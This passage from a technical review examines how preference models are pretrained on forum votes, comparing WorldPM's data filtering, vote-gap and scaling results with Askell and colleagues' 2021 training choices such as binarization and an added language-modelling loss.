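| Longer time on display | Removes the earlier text's advantage |
| Position on the page | Reduces the effect, because the winner usually started lower |
| Votes already visible | Leaves it: a lucky early vote can still lift the later text |
| Length, humour and the author's standing | Leaves them |

### Narrow and wide vote gaps

If a single voter can decide a pair, pairs with narrow vote gaps should contain more noise. Wang and colleagues tested whether this matters by sorting Stack Exchange pairs into four groups by vote gap and training on each group separately. They evaluated the resulting models on five benchmarks, which measure how often a model scores the better response higher; guessing would be right 50% of the time.

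- PPE-Human contains choices made by users of Chatbot Arena.
- PPE-Objective contains responses to questions with checkable answers, including mathematics and code.
- RMB contains pairs that GPT-4 labelled, with checks by people.
- RewardBench covers chat, reasoning and safety, and includes subtly flawed responses designed to mislead.
- RM-Bench covers code, mathematics, safety and chat responses with inserted factual errors.

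| Vote gap | PPE-Human | PPE-Objective | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 63.1 | 59.4 | 73.8 | 79.9 | 75.2 | 70.3 |
| 3–5 | 62.6 | 59.5 | 76.7 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 71.3 |
| 6–10 | 62.3 | 59.3 | 76.1 | 85.5 | 73.2 | 71.3 |
| 11 or more | 62.5 | 60.5 | 74.2 | 85.2 | 71.1 | 70.7 |

The means differ by only one point, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the size of the gap does not affect performance, which is right on average. However, the narrowest gaps did about 5 points worse than the widest on RewardBench and 4 points better on RM-Bench, where accuracy fell steadily as the gap grew. A developer's choice of data would therefore depend on which benchmark mattered more.

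The narrow-gap labels could be noisier even with equal accuracy, because accuracy depends only on the order of two scores, and random errors leave that order intact if there are enough pairs. A calibration test would be more informative.

The groups also differ in how widely their questions were read. A gap of 11 requires a widely read question, while a gap of 1 can separate answers with 1 and 2 votes or with 300 and 301. Narrow-gap pairs may have held up because they cover more obscure questions, or because timing distorts the wide gaps more. The experiment does not separate these explanations, but it gives developers a good reason not to discard narrow-gap pairs automatically, especially as they are plentiful.

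### Filtering with an existing preference model

Wang and colleagues at first assumed that forum data was noisy and put considerable effort into cleaning it. Their main method was to score both answers in each pair with Qwen-2.5-72B-RM, an existing preference model with 72 billion parameters, and remove the pair if the answer with fewer votes scored higher. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the remaining pairs.

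| Benchmark | Quora | Quora, filtered | Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE-Human | 60.2 | 62.2 | 62.8 | 63.5 |
| PPE-Objective | 57.7 | 62.9 | 62.1 | 64.1 |
| RMB | 66.1 | 76.1 | 76.7 | 76.3 |
| RewardBench | 69.0 | 85.4 | 84.4 | 84.9 |
| RM-Bench | 60.9 | 74.4 | 72.5 | 73.5 |

Filtering made a large difference to the data from Quora, a general question-and-answer site, but little difference to the data from Stack Exchange. Wang and colleagues attribute this to stricter quality control at Stack Exchange, and the large gap between the two sites before filtering fits that explanation. After filtering, Quora matched Stack Exchange on most of the benchmarks. This could be because the filter removed Quora's bad labels, or because both datasets now mainly reflected the filter's preferences.

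A larger experiment with 2 million Stack Exchange pairs gave a similar result. Wang and colleagues added a second filter, Athene-70B-RM, and also tried keeping only the pairs that both filters approved. With both filters, accuracy rose from 63.2 to 65.5 on PPE-Objective and from 74.0 to 75.6 on RM-Bench, but fell from 85.9 to 85.7 on RewardBench. The smaller model still scored below the Qwen filter itself, which reached 91.9 on RewardBench and 84.5 on RM-Bench.

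Filtering millions of pairs with a 72-billion-parameter model is also expensive, and a developer who already has such a model has less need for forum votes. For Stack Exchange, the results support using the votes as they are.

### Whether the rejected pairs are noise

Wang and colleagues also trained on the pairs the filter had rejected, using the voters' original labels. They grouped pairs by margin, which is the filter's score for the answer with more votes minus its score for the other answer. A negative margin means the filter gave the higher score to the answer with fewer votes.

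| Filter's margin for the voters' choice | RewardBench | RewardBench, inverted | Mean of five benchmarks, inverted where the margin is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 to 10 | 85.4 | – | 72.9 |
| 0 to 0.7 | 84.5 | – | 72.0 |
| −1.6 to 0 | 20.3 | 79.7 | 71.4 |
| −10 to −1.6 | 15.8 | 84.2 | 72.9 |

A model trained on the most strongly rejected pairs chose the better response on RewardBench only 15.8% of the time. Reversing its choices would give 84.2%, close to the score of a model trained on the pairs the filter kept. Wang and colleagues took this as evidence that rejected pairs carry as much usable information as accepted ones, but with the preferences reversed. They concluded that researchers should treat such contradictions as genuine human preferences, from which a model can learn what voters have in common, rather than assume they are noise.

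The result doesn't support that conclusion, because the filter chose the pairs. It rejected a pair exactly when its ranking contradicted the label, so picking the answer the filter ranked lower predicts every label in the rejected group. A model trained on this group can succeed by learning to reverse the filter's ranking, whatever caused the voters to disagree.

Random labels would produce the same pattern. If someone labelled a million pairs by coin toss and ran the filter over them, it would keep about half, where the labels matched the ones it would have assigned, and reject the other half, where the labels were the opposite. Models trained on the two halves would learn nearly opposite preferences, even though the original labels contained no human preference.

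Swapping every label and reversing the sign of every score leaves the pairwise loss unchanged. Training on the rejected pairs with the filter's labels should therefore give about the inverted accuracy, which is 84.2% on RewardBench. Across the five benchmarks, the strongly rejected pairs average 72.9 when inverted, the same as the strongly accepted pairs. The model learned about equally well from the filter's labels whether or not the voters had agreed with them, so the votes added no visible information on these benchmarks once the filter had ranked a pair.

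This does not show that the rejected labels are noise. The filter favours certain kinds of answer, and Wang and colleagues are right that filtering pushes a new model to favour them too. Voters may have valued an unusual solution that the filter missed. Their label may also reflect bias, such as extra votes for the worse answer because it was posted much earlier. Such bias is neither random error nor a preference for the text.

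The success of unfiltered Stack Exchange data doesn't show whether the rejected pairs are more than random noise. They do little harm when mixed with the rest, but so would a moderate amount of random noise. On Quora data, however, removing the rejected pairs raised RewardBench accuracy by more than 16 points, so whatever those pairs recorded conflicted with what the benchmarks reward.

A better test could use the existing data to check whether rejections become much rarer as the vote gap widens. They should if they come from chance, because a few stray votes cannot reverse a lead of 50. If the filter also rejects many wide-gap pairs, something systematic must explain the disagreement. New readers could then compare the answers in those pairs without seeing the votes, dates or authors' names. If they sided with the original voters, that would be evidence that the votes reflected genuine preference.

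### Preferences that written criteria miss

Some votes may look like noise because nobody has written down what voters are responding to. Spangher and colleagues tried to measure how much of people's preference comes from such unwritten factors. They collected 2.8 million texts with 317 million judgments from seven fields: mathematics, coding, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. Most of the judgments come from vote and engagement totals, and about 16 million are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes.

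The records come from people who were not judging for a research project, and they fall into three groups. Gatekeepers accept or reject a text, as when an asker accepts an answer. Curators pick the best from a pool, as when someone on Stack Overflow awards a bounty, a reward in reputation points, to one answer. Communities vote, cite or follow.

For each of 42 prediction tasks, the researchers built three models:

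1. A verifiable model uses only computer programs, which might check a formula or run tests on code.
2. An articulable model adds criteria written in words, such as "every inference warranted", which a language model applies to each text.
3. A full model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, learns directly from the texts and the recorded preferences, and may also use the criteria.

The researchers compared the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen successful text above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5. For upvotes on r/WritingPrompts, where people post short stories, the articulable model reached 0.665 and the full model 0.792. The written criteria therefore captured 57% of the full model's improvement over guessing (0.165 of 0.292). The researchers call the remaining 43% the articulability gap.

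A gap like this might only mean that the researchers had missed some good criteria, so they ran four automated search methods in repeated rounds. They estimated how much remained undiscovered from the rate at which new criteria still appeared. Going from 8 to 144 criteria for story upvotes raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, with a projected limit of 0.668. Better prompts and stronger judges didn't close the gap either.

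Conversely, the full model's lead could come from bias. To check, the researchers looked for features that predicted success without reflecting the quality of the work. They tested whether scrambled text still predicted the outcome, whether a feature stood in for something like genre, and whether a language model rated it irrelevant to quality. They then removed the feature from the text, compared texts that shared it, or subtracted its estimated effect from the models' scores.

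Data from Math Stack Exchange shows why balancing was necessary. The researchers counted an answer as good if the asker had accepted it and it had at least 3 votes, and as bad if its vote total was zero or negative. In an early version of the dataset, a simple classifier could predict the label from the question alone with an AUC of 0.65, because some questions attract successful answers whatever the answers contain. After balancing, the question alone predicted the label no better than chance, while a classifier using the words of the answer still reached an AUC of 0.62. Ranked pairs avoid this problem because both answers respond to the same question.

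The full model outperformed the written criteria in every field. The gap was 8–26% of predictable preference across the mathematics tasks, 8–28% in coding, and 34–39% in creative writing and peer review. Even in mathematics, programs that checked correctness barely predicted which answer an asker would accept, with an AUC of at most 0.55. Written criteria, such as whether the argument was clear and skipped no steps, predicted it better, with an AUC of 0.65–0.66.

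Community votes had the largest gaps and curators' choices the smallest, and gaps tended to grow with the number of people judging (a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks). For forum data, this suggests that a list of criteria describes an expert's choices more completely than a crowd's preferences.

The practical effect on Stack Exchange may still be small. When choosing among answers to the same mathematics question, the full model picked the accepted one about 7 percentage points more often than the articulable model did. On votes, its advantage was only 1.4 points.

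Spangher and colleagues claim only to have ruled out several other explanations for the gap, not to have proved that it consists of tacit knowledge, meaning standards people share but cannot put into words. The size of the gap also depends on how thoroughly they removed bias. As they corrected for more irrelevant features in the story data, the full model's AUC fell from 0.79 towards 0.73. Unless the same corrections weaken the articulable model too, the gap for stories would be about half the headline gap. Edit notes remained in the Math Stack Exchange texts, so part of the full model's lead on that site could come from traces of popularity.

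The study nevertheless supports Wang and colleagues' argument better than the mirror-image experiment does. A full model can predict some choices that explicit criteria miss, so those choices cannot be random. A filter that applied only explicit criteria would remove some of them along with the errors.

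## Training choices that decide whether pretraining transfers

Preference pretraining transfers if it makes a model more accurate after fine-tuning on a different dataset. Pretraining on forum votes may not transfer, because a model can predict many votes from superficial features such as length. In 2021, Askell and colleagues tested four changes to the training procedure. Pretraining helped with one of them, an added language-modelling loss, but eventually did harm without it.

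Each change was judged by its effect after fine-tuning. A model was trained first on forum or Wikipedia pairs, then on a limited number of pairs from a target task. It then scored unseen pairs from that task. The targets were the article summaries of Learn to Summarize, the common-sense questions of HellaSwag, and the five parts of Ethics, a moral-judgment benchmark that includes the Utilitarianism test.

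Fine-tuning changed the models only a little. With 32 pairs in a batch, one pass through 500 pairs takes about 16 updates. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was a tenth of the rate used in preference pretraining. Useful or harmful behaviors learned in pretraining could therefore easily persist.

### Adding a language-modelling loss

During preference pretraining, a model can go on learning to predict text while it learns to score it. Askell and colleagues added the two losses together:

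total loss = λ × pairwise loss + μ × language loss

The language loss is the negative log-probability the model assigns to the tokens of the better text, including the prompt. The weights λ and μ set how much each part counts.

The language loss affects scores without training the score layer, because it trains the underlying network that produces both the scores and the next-token predictions. It also gives far more feedback per text, since a ranked pair provides one comparison while a better text of 1,000 tokens provides about 1,000 predictions. It adds little computation because the network has to process the better text anyway.

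Askell and colleagues compared the possible combinations on Reddit pairs, then fine-tuned every version on summaries and on HellaSwag with both weights at 1:

| λ | μ | Pretraining | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | None | Baseline |
| 0 | 1 | Language loss only | About the same as the baseline |
| 1 | 0 | Pairwise loss only | Better with few fine-tuning pairs, worse with more |
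| 1 | 1 | Both losses | Better throughout |

They report the same pattern for their other pretraining and fine-tuning datasets. The language-only version shows that the gain required the comparisons, not just more Reddit text.

They suggest that the pairwise loss fails on its own because it lets a model rely on trivial features, such as the length of a text or how often certain tokens occur. If the longer text wins 60% of pairs, a model can lower its average loss from 0.69 to 0.67 by scoring the longer text in each pair 0.4 points higher, without learning anything about content. Relying on such features might help slightly on a new task with little data, but hurt once there is enough data to learn better rules. Predicting the next word of a good answer requires grammar, facts and some sense of the subject, so the language loss should keep the network using more substantial features.

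The result may also be explained by training on comparisons alone damaging what the network learned as a language model, with the language loss preventing that damage. Applying the language loss to ordinary web pages instead of the better answers could test this. If transfer improved just as much, preserving the old abilities would be enough to explain the improvement.

The four versions also do not establish the best weighting of the pairwise and language losses. Setting both weights to 1 does not make the losses equally influential, because their sizes differ. The pairwise loss starts at about 0.69 for an undecided model, whereas the language loss depends on how predictable the text is and on whether the developer sums or averages it over tokens.

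### Marking the end of the text

A few final words can reverse the meaning of an answer. Adding "for about a minute" to "Restarting the router fixed it" shows that the restart didn't solve the problem. The hidden state after "fixed it" is the same with or without those extra words, because it cannot depend on later words. If the developer takes the score from whichever token comes last, the hidden state has to produce a sensible score at every point where the text might end.

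Askell and colleagues solved this by adding a special end-of-context token to every text and taking the score from that token. Because the token always marks the end of the text, the network can form its final estimate there. They reused the token that normally marks the start of a sequence, and suggest that many others would work.

The token improved accuracy both with and without preference pretraining, so it helps preference models in general rather than transfer in particular. The researchers call the benefit clear in one place and occasional in another. Since the token adds almost no computation, it is worth using even if it helps only occasionally. The researchers' one condition was that a model pretrained with the token also had it in fine-tuning.

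### Turning ranked pairs into good and bad examples

Binarization replaces the question of which text is better with the question of whether each text is good. For every ranked pair in which A beat B, Askell and colleagues made two new pairs:

- GOOD:A ranks above BAD:A.
- BAD:B ranks above GOOD:B.

Each new pair contains two copies of the same text, one labeled GOOD and the other BAD. In the Wikipedia example of a town founded in 1286, the GOOD copy of the restored section ranks above the BAD copy. For the vandalized section, which gives the year as 1986, the BAD copy ranks higher.

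The effect is easiest to see by writing d(x) for the difference between the scores of a text under its two labels:

d(x) = score(GOOD:x) − score(BAD:x)

The pairwise loss on the two new pairs then adds up to

loss = log(1 + exp(−d(A))) + log(1 + exp(d(B)))

Binarization uses the standard loss for two-class classification. Training raises d(A) and lowers d(B) without comparing A and B directly. If texts of a certain kind win 73% of their original pairs, the best value of d for them is 1, and if they win half, it is 0. The scores are therefore graded, although each label has only two values.

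Unlike ranked pairs, binarized data doesn't directly teach the model how to rank unlabelled texts, because every text in it is labelled. The model has to score unlabelled texts in fine-tuning. Pretraining on binarized data can still build up the features that separate good texts from bad ones.

Models pretrained on binarized data averaged about 5 percentage points higher accuracy on the target tasks than models pretrained on plain ranked pairs when fine-tuned on 500 pairs, and about 2 points higher when fine-tuned on 5,000. The difference varied a lot between tasks. The researchers adopted binarization, the combined loss and the end-of-context token as their standard procedure, so their main results on preference pretraining reflect all three together rather than ranked pairs alone.

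Binarization complicates the comparison because it doubles the number of pairs, from 8.3 million to 16.6 million for the mixture of all three sources. One pass through the data therefore contains twice as many updates, and Askell and colleagues describe no adjustment for this. Binarization also changes the language loss, which applies to the higher-ranked text in each pair. In half of the binarized pairs, that text is BAD:B. Taken literally, the procedure also trains the model to predict the worse texts, each after the label "BAD".

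Some of the gain may also come from similar formatting. Four of the five Ethics tests require a yes-or-no judgment, and the researchers set these up as pairs in which the same text ends in a right or a wrong label. Binarized pretraining uses the same kind of pair, except for the position of the label. If the similarity helps, the gain should be larger on those four tests than on summaries and HellaSwag, but the reported averages of 5 and 2 points combine them all, so they can't show whether it is.

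### The unscrambling hypothesis

The advantage of binarization surprised some of the researchers, because preference models are meant to rank things. They proposed that pretraining on ranked pairs teaches a model a detailed ordering of texts, which may be very different from the one the target task needs. For example, forum voters might rank a long worked answer above a short one, while judges of summaries might prefer the shorter text. Fine-tuning would then have to undo the old ordering before the model could learn the new one. Binarized pretraining would leave less to undo, because it teaches only a looser sense of good and bad.

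To test this, Askell and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which they controlled how far the two orders differed. It worked as follows:

1. Take all 676 ordered pairs of capital letters, such as AC and PQ, as symbols, and give them a random order from best to worst. The text for each symbol is the symbol repeated several times.
2. Make four scrambled versions of the order by swapping randomly chosen symbols 10, 40, 160 or 640 times.
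3. Pretrain one preference model on pairs from each scrambled order.
4. Pretrain a fifth model on good/bad labels, with the first half of the original order labelled GOOD and the second half BAD.
5. Fine-tune all five on pairs from the original order, and compare them with a model that had no preference pretraining.

The number of swaps says little by itself. Swapping two symbols also reverses their order relative to everything between them, so a single swap affects hundreds of the 228,150 possible pairs. A rough calculation gives the share of pairs that each scrambled order gets wrong:

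| Random swaps | Researchers' description | Pairs in the wrong order, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Weakly scrambled | 2% |
| 40 | Moderately scrambled | 7% |
| 160 | Strongly scrambled | 23% |
| 640 | Very strongly scrambled | 45% |

A completely random order would get 50% wrong, so 640 swaps leave almost nothing of the original.

The more scrambled the pretraining order, the more fine-tuning pairs a model needed to reach a given accuracy. Beyond a certain point, pretraining on a scrambled order was worse than not pretraining at all. The model pretrained on good/bad labels did about as well as the one pretrained on a moderately scrambled order.

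That match supports the hypothesis more strongly than it may seem to. Good/bad labels give the order of two symbols only when the symbols come from different halves, which is true of about half of all pairs. A model that learned the labels perfectly would have to guess the rest and would be right about 75% of the time overall. The moderately scrambled order is right for about 93% of pairs, yet it gave no clear advantage. Wrong information therefore seems to hurt fine-tuning more than missing information does.

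The experiment is less informative about forum data, because its good/bad labels came from the same order that the model would learn next. Labels made by binarizing Stack Exchange votes reflect the voters' order, which may differ from the target task's order. A test closer to forum data would scramble the order before assigning the labels.

The same rough calculation suggests what such a test might show. After 160 swaps, the full order gets 77% of pairs right and 23% wrong. Good/bad labels derived from that order would get about 41% right and 9% wrong, and leave the other half undecided. Binarization would remove a larger fraction of the wrong orderings than of the right ones, but it would still discard nearly half of the right ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the two orders differ.

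Askell and colleagues similarly conclude that the best pretraining data would closely resemble the fine-tuning data, and that binarization is a compromise for developers who don't have such data. By the same reasoning, plain ranked pairs should do better than binarized ones when the forum's preferences are close to the target preferences.

### Model-written text as the worse example

The fourth change kept the better human comment in each Reddit pair but replaced the worse one with a sample from a language model. Askell and colleagues had first trained this 2.7-billion-parameter model to imitate the better comments. The number of pairs stayed the same.

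This transferred much better to HellaSwag, and somewhat better to summaries, than pretraining on the original Reddit pairs. Some results on the Ethics tests improved and others declined.

The researchers suspect that the pattern depends on which target tasks contain machine-written text. A language model wrote all the wrong answers in HellaSwag and many of the summaries, but none of the Ethics tests. A preference model could have gained accuracy by learning to recognize machine-written text. That skill is useful on HellaSwag, where the human ending is always right, but it helps little in choosing between two replies from an assistant, because a model wrote both.

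The method needs only one good human text per pair, so it could use forum questions with a single answer. But its labels are correct only if the human text is better than the model's substitute. That was a reasonable assumption for a 2.7-billion-parameter model in 2021. A much stronger model would write some substitutes that are better than the Reddit comments they are paired with, and those pairs would be labeled wrongly.

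Combining sources after fine-tuning improved accuracy less than changing the pairs did. The researchers pretrained one model on Reddit and another on Stack Exchange, then fine-tuned both on summaries. Combining the two models raised accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

### How WorldPM trained

Wang and colleagues used a simpler procedure for WorldPM four years later. They describe training on ordinary ranked pairs with the pairwise loss and no language loss. Their score layer replaces the language model's last layer, so the model has no output for predicting the next token.

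The two projects differed in most other settings as well:

| Setting | Askell and colleagues, 2021 | Wang and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 13 million to 52 billion parameters | 1.5 to 72 billion parameters |
| Starting point | Anthropic's own language models | Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models |
| Ranked pairs | 8.3 million, doubled by binarization | About 15 million |
| Pairs per batch | 512 | About 10,000 |
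| Updates in one pass | About 32,000 | 1,536 |
| Learning rate | A tenth of the language-pretraining rate | 0.000003 |
| Maximum text length | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Loss | Pairwise plus language loss | Pairwise loss |

The 2021 column describes pretraining on the full mixture. Both projects went through the data once and held the learning rate constant, except that Wang and colleagues raised it gradually over the first tenth of training.

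Larger batches make each update less noisy, because random errors in individual labels partly cancel out. With about twenty times as many pairs, that noise should be about a quarter as large. Wang and colleagues tested batches of 2,500 to 40,000 pairs on a 7-billion-parameter model and found that larger ones always did better. But every run had 256 updates, so the run with the largest batches used about 10 million pairs and the run with the smallest only 640,000. The extra data alone could explain the improvement, so the result doesn't establish whether a developer with a fixed supply of pairs should use larger batches, only that they work better for a fixed number of updates.

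The learning rate mattered less. Rates of 0.000001, 0.000003 and 0.00001 gave similar results, with the middle one slightly ahead.

WorldPM did transfer, since in most tests models that started from it and then trained on human comparisons were more accurate than models that started from an ordinary language model. On the 2021 evidence, the pairwise loss alone should have made them less accurate once there were enough fine-tuning pairs.

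### What "binary" means in WorldPM

Wang and colleagues say they follow the "binary" approach of the 2021 work, but the procedure they describe doesn't use GOOD or BAD labels. Their examples of training data consist of a question, a chosen response and a rejected one, so the binary approach probably doesn't explain their success.

The sample code in Alibaba's model card for Qwen's *WorldPM-72B* matches this description. It passes in a question and an answer, without a label, and returns one score. In the card's example, careful advice on sleeping better scores 0.63, and a flippant reply that suggests taking pills scores −1.64. The gap of 2.27 corresponds to a 91% chance that a judge would prefer the careful advice.

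A model trained only on binarized pairs would not normally predict preferences between unlabelled responses. Its training would set only the difference between a text's scores under two labels, so a user would have to score every answer twice, once with each label. In the 2021 experiments, fine-tuning in the format of the target task removed this problem. But Wang and colleagues also tested WorldPM before any fine-tuning, and it predicted preferences well on unlabelled responses.

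The most likely explanation is that the two sources use "binary" differently. The WorldPM model card describes preference modelling as having "only binary signals (indicating which response is preferred)", which is true of any ranked pair because one of its two texts wins. Askell and colleagues used "binary" for data in which each text belongs to one of two classes, and they contrasted this with ranked pairs. WorldPM therefore appears to use ranked pairs, the format that did worse in their comparison.

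The model card also shows that Qwen kept one of the earlier choices in WorldPM, taking the score from a special token that marks the end of the text.

### Why plain pairs may have been enough

WorldPM shows that pretraining on plain pairs can transfer, but Wang and colleagues did not test whether adding the good/bad labels or language loss from 2021 would have helped. Several differences between the projects could explain why WorldPM did well without them.

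The missing labels are the easier part to explain. In the 2021 experiments, binarization had an advantage of 5 points with 500 fine-tuning pairs but only 2 points with 5,000. WorldPM's three fine-tuning datasets have about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. If the advantage kept shrinking with more data, binarization would have made little difference at those sizes.

WorldPM's target tasks were also closer to its pretraining data. Its fine-tuning datasets mostly compare an assistant's answers to questions and instructions, which resemble Stack Exchange answers more than moral dilemmas or the endings of short scenes do. If the pretraining and target preferences are similar, fine-tuning has less of the learned order to undo, and the symbol experiment suggests that a detailed order is then worth keeping.

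The number of fine-tuning pairs can't explain why WorldPM's pretraining helped without a language loss. In 2021, pretraining with the pairwise loss alone helped when there were few fine-tuning pairs and hurt when there were more. If that pattern held, WorldPM should have done worst on its largest fine-tuning datasets. Its gains did shrink as the datasets grew, but most remained positive.

Longer preference pretraining could explain this. Wang and colleagues found that their models also relied too heavily on length at first. Early in training, accuracy was 82% on pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% on pairs in which they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the pairs favoring shorter answers then rose steadily, while accuracy on the others held up. If trivial features were the problem in 2021, more data may have solved it by making the model learn rules that fit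 both groups. The published 2021 comparison of losses used 1.1 million ranked pairs from Reddit, while WorldPM used 15 million pairs.

Reddit was also the weaker source when Wang and colleagues compared it with Stack Exchange. Reddit's weakness cannot be the whole explanation, because Askell and colleagues saw the same pattern on their other datasets, including 5.8 million ranked pairs from Stack Exchange.

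The starting model and the size of the updates may matter too. A newer language model may already represent correctness and relevance clearly enough for training with the pairwise loss to use them. If the language loss worked mainly by preventing damage to the network, WorldPM's 1,536 low-noise updates may have done less damage than the 32,000 noisier updates of 2021. The number of updates isn't enough to tell, because the total change also depends on the learning rates, which the two projects report in different units.

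A direct test would need four pretraining runs from the same language model: plain or binarized pairs, each with and without the language loss. All four would have to use the same texts and number of updates, and each resulting model would then be fine-tuned on sets ranging from 500 to 100,000 pairs. Until someone runs this test, the choice depends on the fine-tuning data. For a few hundred comparisons on an unusual task, the 2021 results favour binarized pairs and the combined loss. For several thousand comparisons of assistant responses, WorldPM provides good grounds for starting with the simpler procedure.

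## What a model learns from forum votes alone

A preference model trained only on forum votes can rank an assistant's responses, even though it was trained on answers that forum members wrote for one another. How well it ranks them depends on the forum, the size of the model and whether the test has right answers.

### Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora

To choose a source for WorldPM, Wang and colleagues took 800,000 ranked pairs from each of three forums and trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model, on each set. They also trained copies on individual parts of Stack Exchange. The table shows how often, as a percentage, each model scored the better response higher on the five benchmarks used in the filtering experiments.

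| Training data | PPE-Human | PPE-Objective | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 | 62.8 |
| Stack Exchange, all topics | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 | 71.7 |
| Math Stack Exchange only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 | 71.6 |
| Stack Overflow only | 63.3 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 74.9 | 71.9 |
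| All other Stack Exchange sites | 62.7 | 62.0 | 76.2 | 85.7 | 72.3 | 71.8 |

Training on Stack Exchange votes gave higher scores than training on Reddit or Quora votes on every benchmark, by about 9 points on average. Reddit and Quora were level on average but had different weaknesses. Reddit scored 8 points higher than Quora on RewardBench, but only 5 points better than guessing on PPE-Human, which tests how well a model predicts the choices of Chatbot Arena users.

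The researchers also tested each model on the other forums' votes and on HelpSteer2, a set of responses rated by trained annotators. Among the forum models, the one trained on Stack Exchange generalized best, so the researchers used Stack Exchange alone for WorldPM.

RewardBench has become easy, so an accuracy of 84.4% on it is less impressive than it sounds. Models score about 20 points lower on average on its successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025). Fixed benchmarks, the source of all WorldPM's results before fine-tuning, can also overstate how good a model is. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) searches for contentious cases instead of using a fixed test set. Its ranking of models differed substantially from RewardBench 2's, and one model that did well on RewardBench 2 did much worse on the contentious cases.

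### One subject is nearly enough

The model trained only on mathematics questions matched the one trained on all topics, even on everyday chat. In the last row of the table, more than 170 smaller sites on diverse subjects did as well as Stack Overflow, so it is unlikely that Stack Exchange does well because the benchmarks contain a lot of code and mathematics.

Wang and colleagues conclude that preferences don't depend on subject and that users of one forum share consistent standards. The comparison supports the second conclusion better than the first. All Stack Exchange sites have similar rules, the same voting system, and members who expect a direct answer to a stated question. Changing the subject within Stack Exchange made little difference, while changing the forum lowered performance by 9 points.

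The votes may also contribute less to the benchmark scores than they appear to. The language model has already learned from ordinary text what a relevant, coherent answer looks like, and the ranked pairs may mainly train the score layer to use that information. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, trained preference models on the beginnings and endings of web documents, without votes or any other human labels, and these models also improved on RewardBench. Part of the gain from forum data could therefore come from learning which text fits a prompt rather than what readers liked.

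A direct check would train two models on the same Stack Exchange questions. One would learn from the votes, and the other would learn to prefer a question's own answer to one taken from elsewhere. The difference in their benchmark scores would estimate what the votes contribute.

### Model size in the 2021 experiments

Askell and colleagues had already examined how preference pretraining improves with model size. They trained models of seven sizes on each public source and on the mixture, and measured the loss on held-out pairs from the same source.

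Larger models had lower losses, but the 52-billion-parameter model departed from the trend set by the smaller ones. The researchers did not know why and suggested three possible causes:

- The model had too little data for its size.
- The labels were too unpredictable for the loss to fall much further.
- The training settings were poorly chosen for a model that large.

Unpredictable labels limit how low a model's loss can go. If the best possible prediction for every pair is a 73% chance that one item is preferred, the average loss cannot fall below 0.58, however large the model.

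The 52-billion-parameter model nevertheless transferred significantly better than the smaller ones after fine-tuning, so its loss on forum pairs was a poor guide to its usefulness. The loss curves also measured success only on the kind of data used in training, so they could not show whether a model trained on votes would predict the preferences of people other than the voters.

### Three kinds of test

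WorldPM addressed that question with 12 test sets from outside the forums. Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on all the Stack Exchange pairs and tracked the pairwise loss on each test set during training. They sorted the test sets into three groups.

Adversarial tests pair a sound response with one that looks good but has a hidden flaw. If the question is how to store fresh basil, the flawed response might be a polished guide to growing it. The three tests in this group are RewardBench's LLMBar questions, RM-Bench's chat section and OffsetBias, which includes off-topic responses.

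Objective tests have answers that can be checked. A typical pair is two worked solutions to a mathematics problem, only one of which reaches the right answer. The six tests cover code (MBPP-Plus and HumanEvalPack), mathematics (MATH), knowledge (MMLU-Pro and the very difficult science questions of GPQA), and instructions that a program can verify (IFEval).

Subjective tests record which response a judge liked better, such as which of two draft cover letters a user chose. The judges were Chatbot Arena users in one test, HelpSteer2's trained annotators in another, and GPT-4 in the third.

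Even on a test with checkable answers, a preference model can score well by favoring short programs instead of recognizing correct ones. MBPP-Plus uses correct and incorrect programs from four language models, and the shorter program was usually the correct one when Claude 3 Haiku wrote them. The correlation between length and correctness was −0.62 for Claude 3 Haiku, compared with −0.13 to +0.05 for the other three, so Wang and colleagues removed Claude 3 Haiku's programs from the test.

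### What improved with more data

| Tests | 1.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Loss fell | Loss fell | Loss fell |
| Objective | No improvement on any test | Weak fall on MBPP-Plus and IFEval, rise on HumanEvalPack and GPQA | Loss fell on all six |
| Subjective | No lasting fall | No lasting fall | No lasting fall |

Wang and colleagues describe the falling losses as power laws. Under a power law, each doubling of the data cuts the loss by the same percentage:

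loss = a × (number of pairs)^(−b)

If b were 0.1, each doubling would cut the loss by about 7%, and going from 1 million to 15 million pairs would cut it by 24%. The researchers give no fitted values of b. A power law is hard to tell apart from other smooth curves over so few doublings, so the results are better evidence of steady improvement within the range tested than of what would happen at 150 million pairs.

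The adversarial results are the most useful for preference pretraining, because a policy in reinforcement learning can exploit a preference model that gives high scores to polished but unfaithful answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that too little training data may cause this weakness. Even the smallest model got better at detecting such answers, which fits that suggestion.

Objective tests probably require a larger model because recognizing a correct answer to a hard science question takes some of the knowledge needed to answer it. Without that knowledge, a model can only look for general signs of a good answer, and more training on votes may make it more confident in signs that don't indicate correctness. That would explain why the 7-billion-parameter model's losses rose on GPQA and HumanEvalPack.

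Wang and colleagues call the improvement at 72 billion parameters emergent, meaning that it appears only in large models. But they tested only three sizes, and the largest model is about ten times the size of the next largest, so the improvement could appear suddenly at some size in between or develop gradually.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) pretrained preference models to tell the outputs of different policies apart and found a clear power law between model size and validation loss. This shows that one form of preference pretraining can improve predictably with size, but the method uses no votes.

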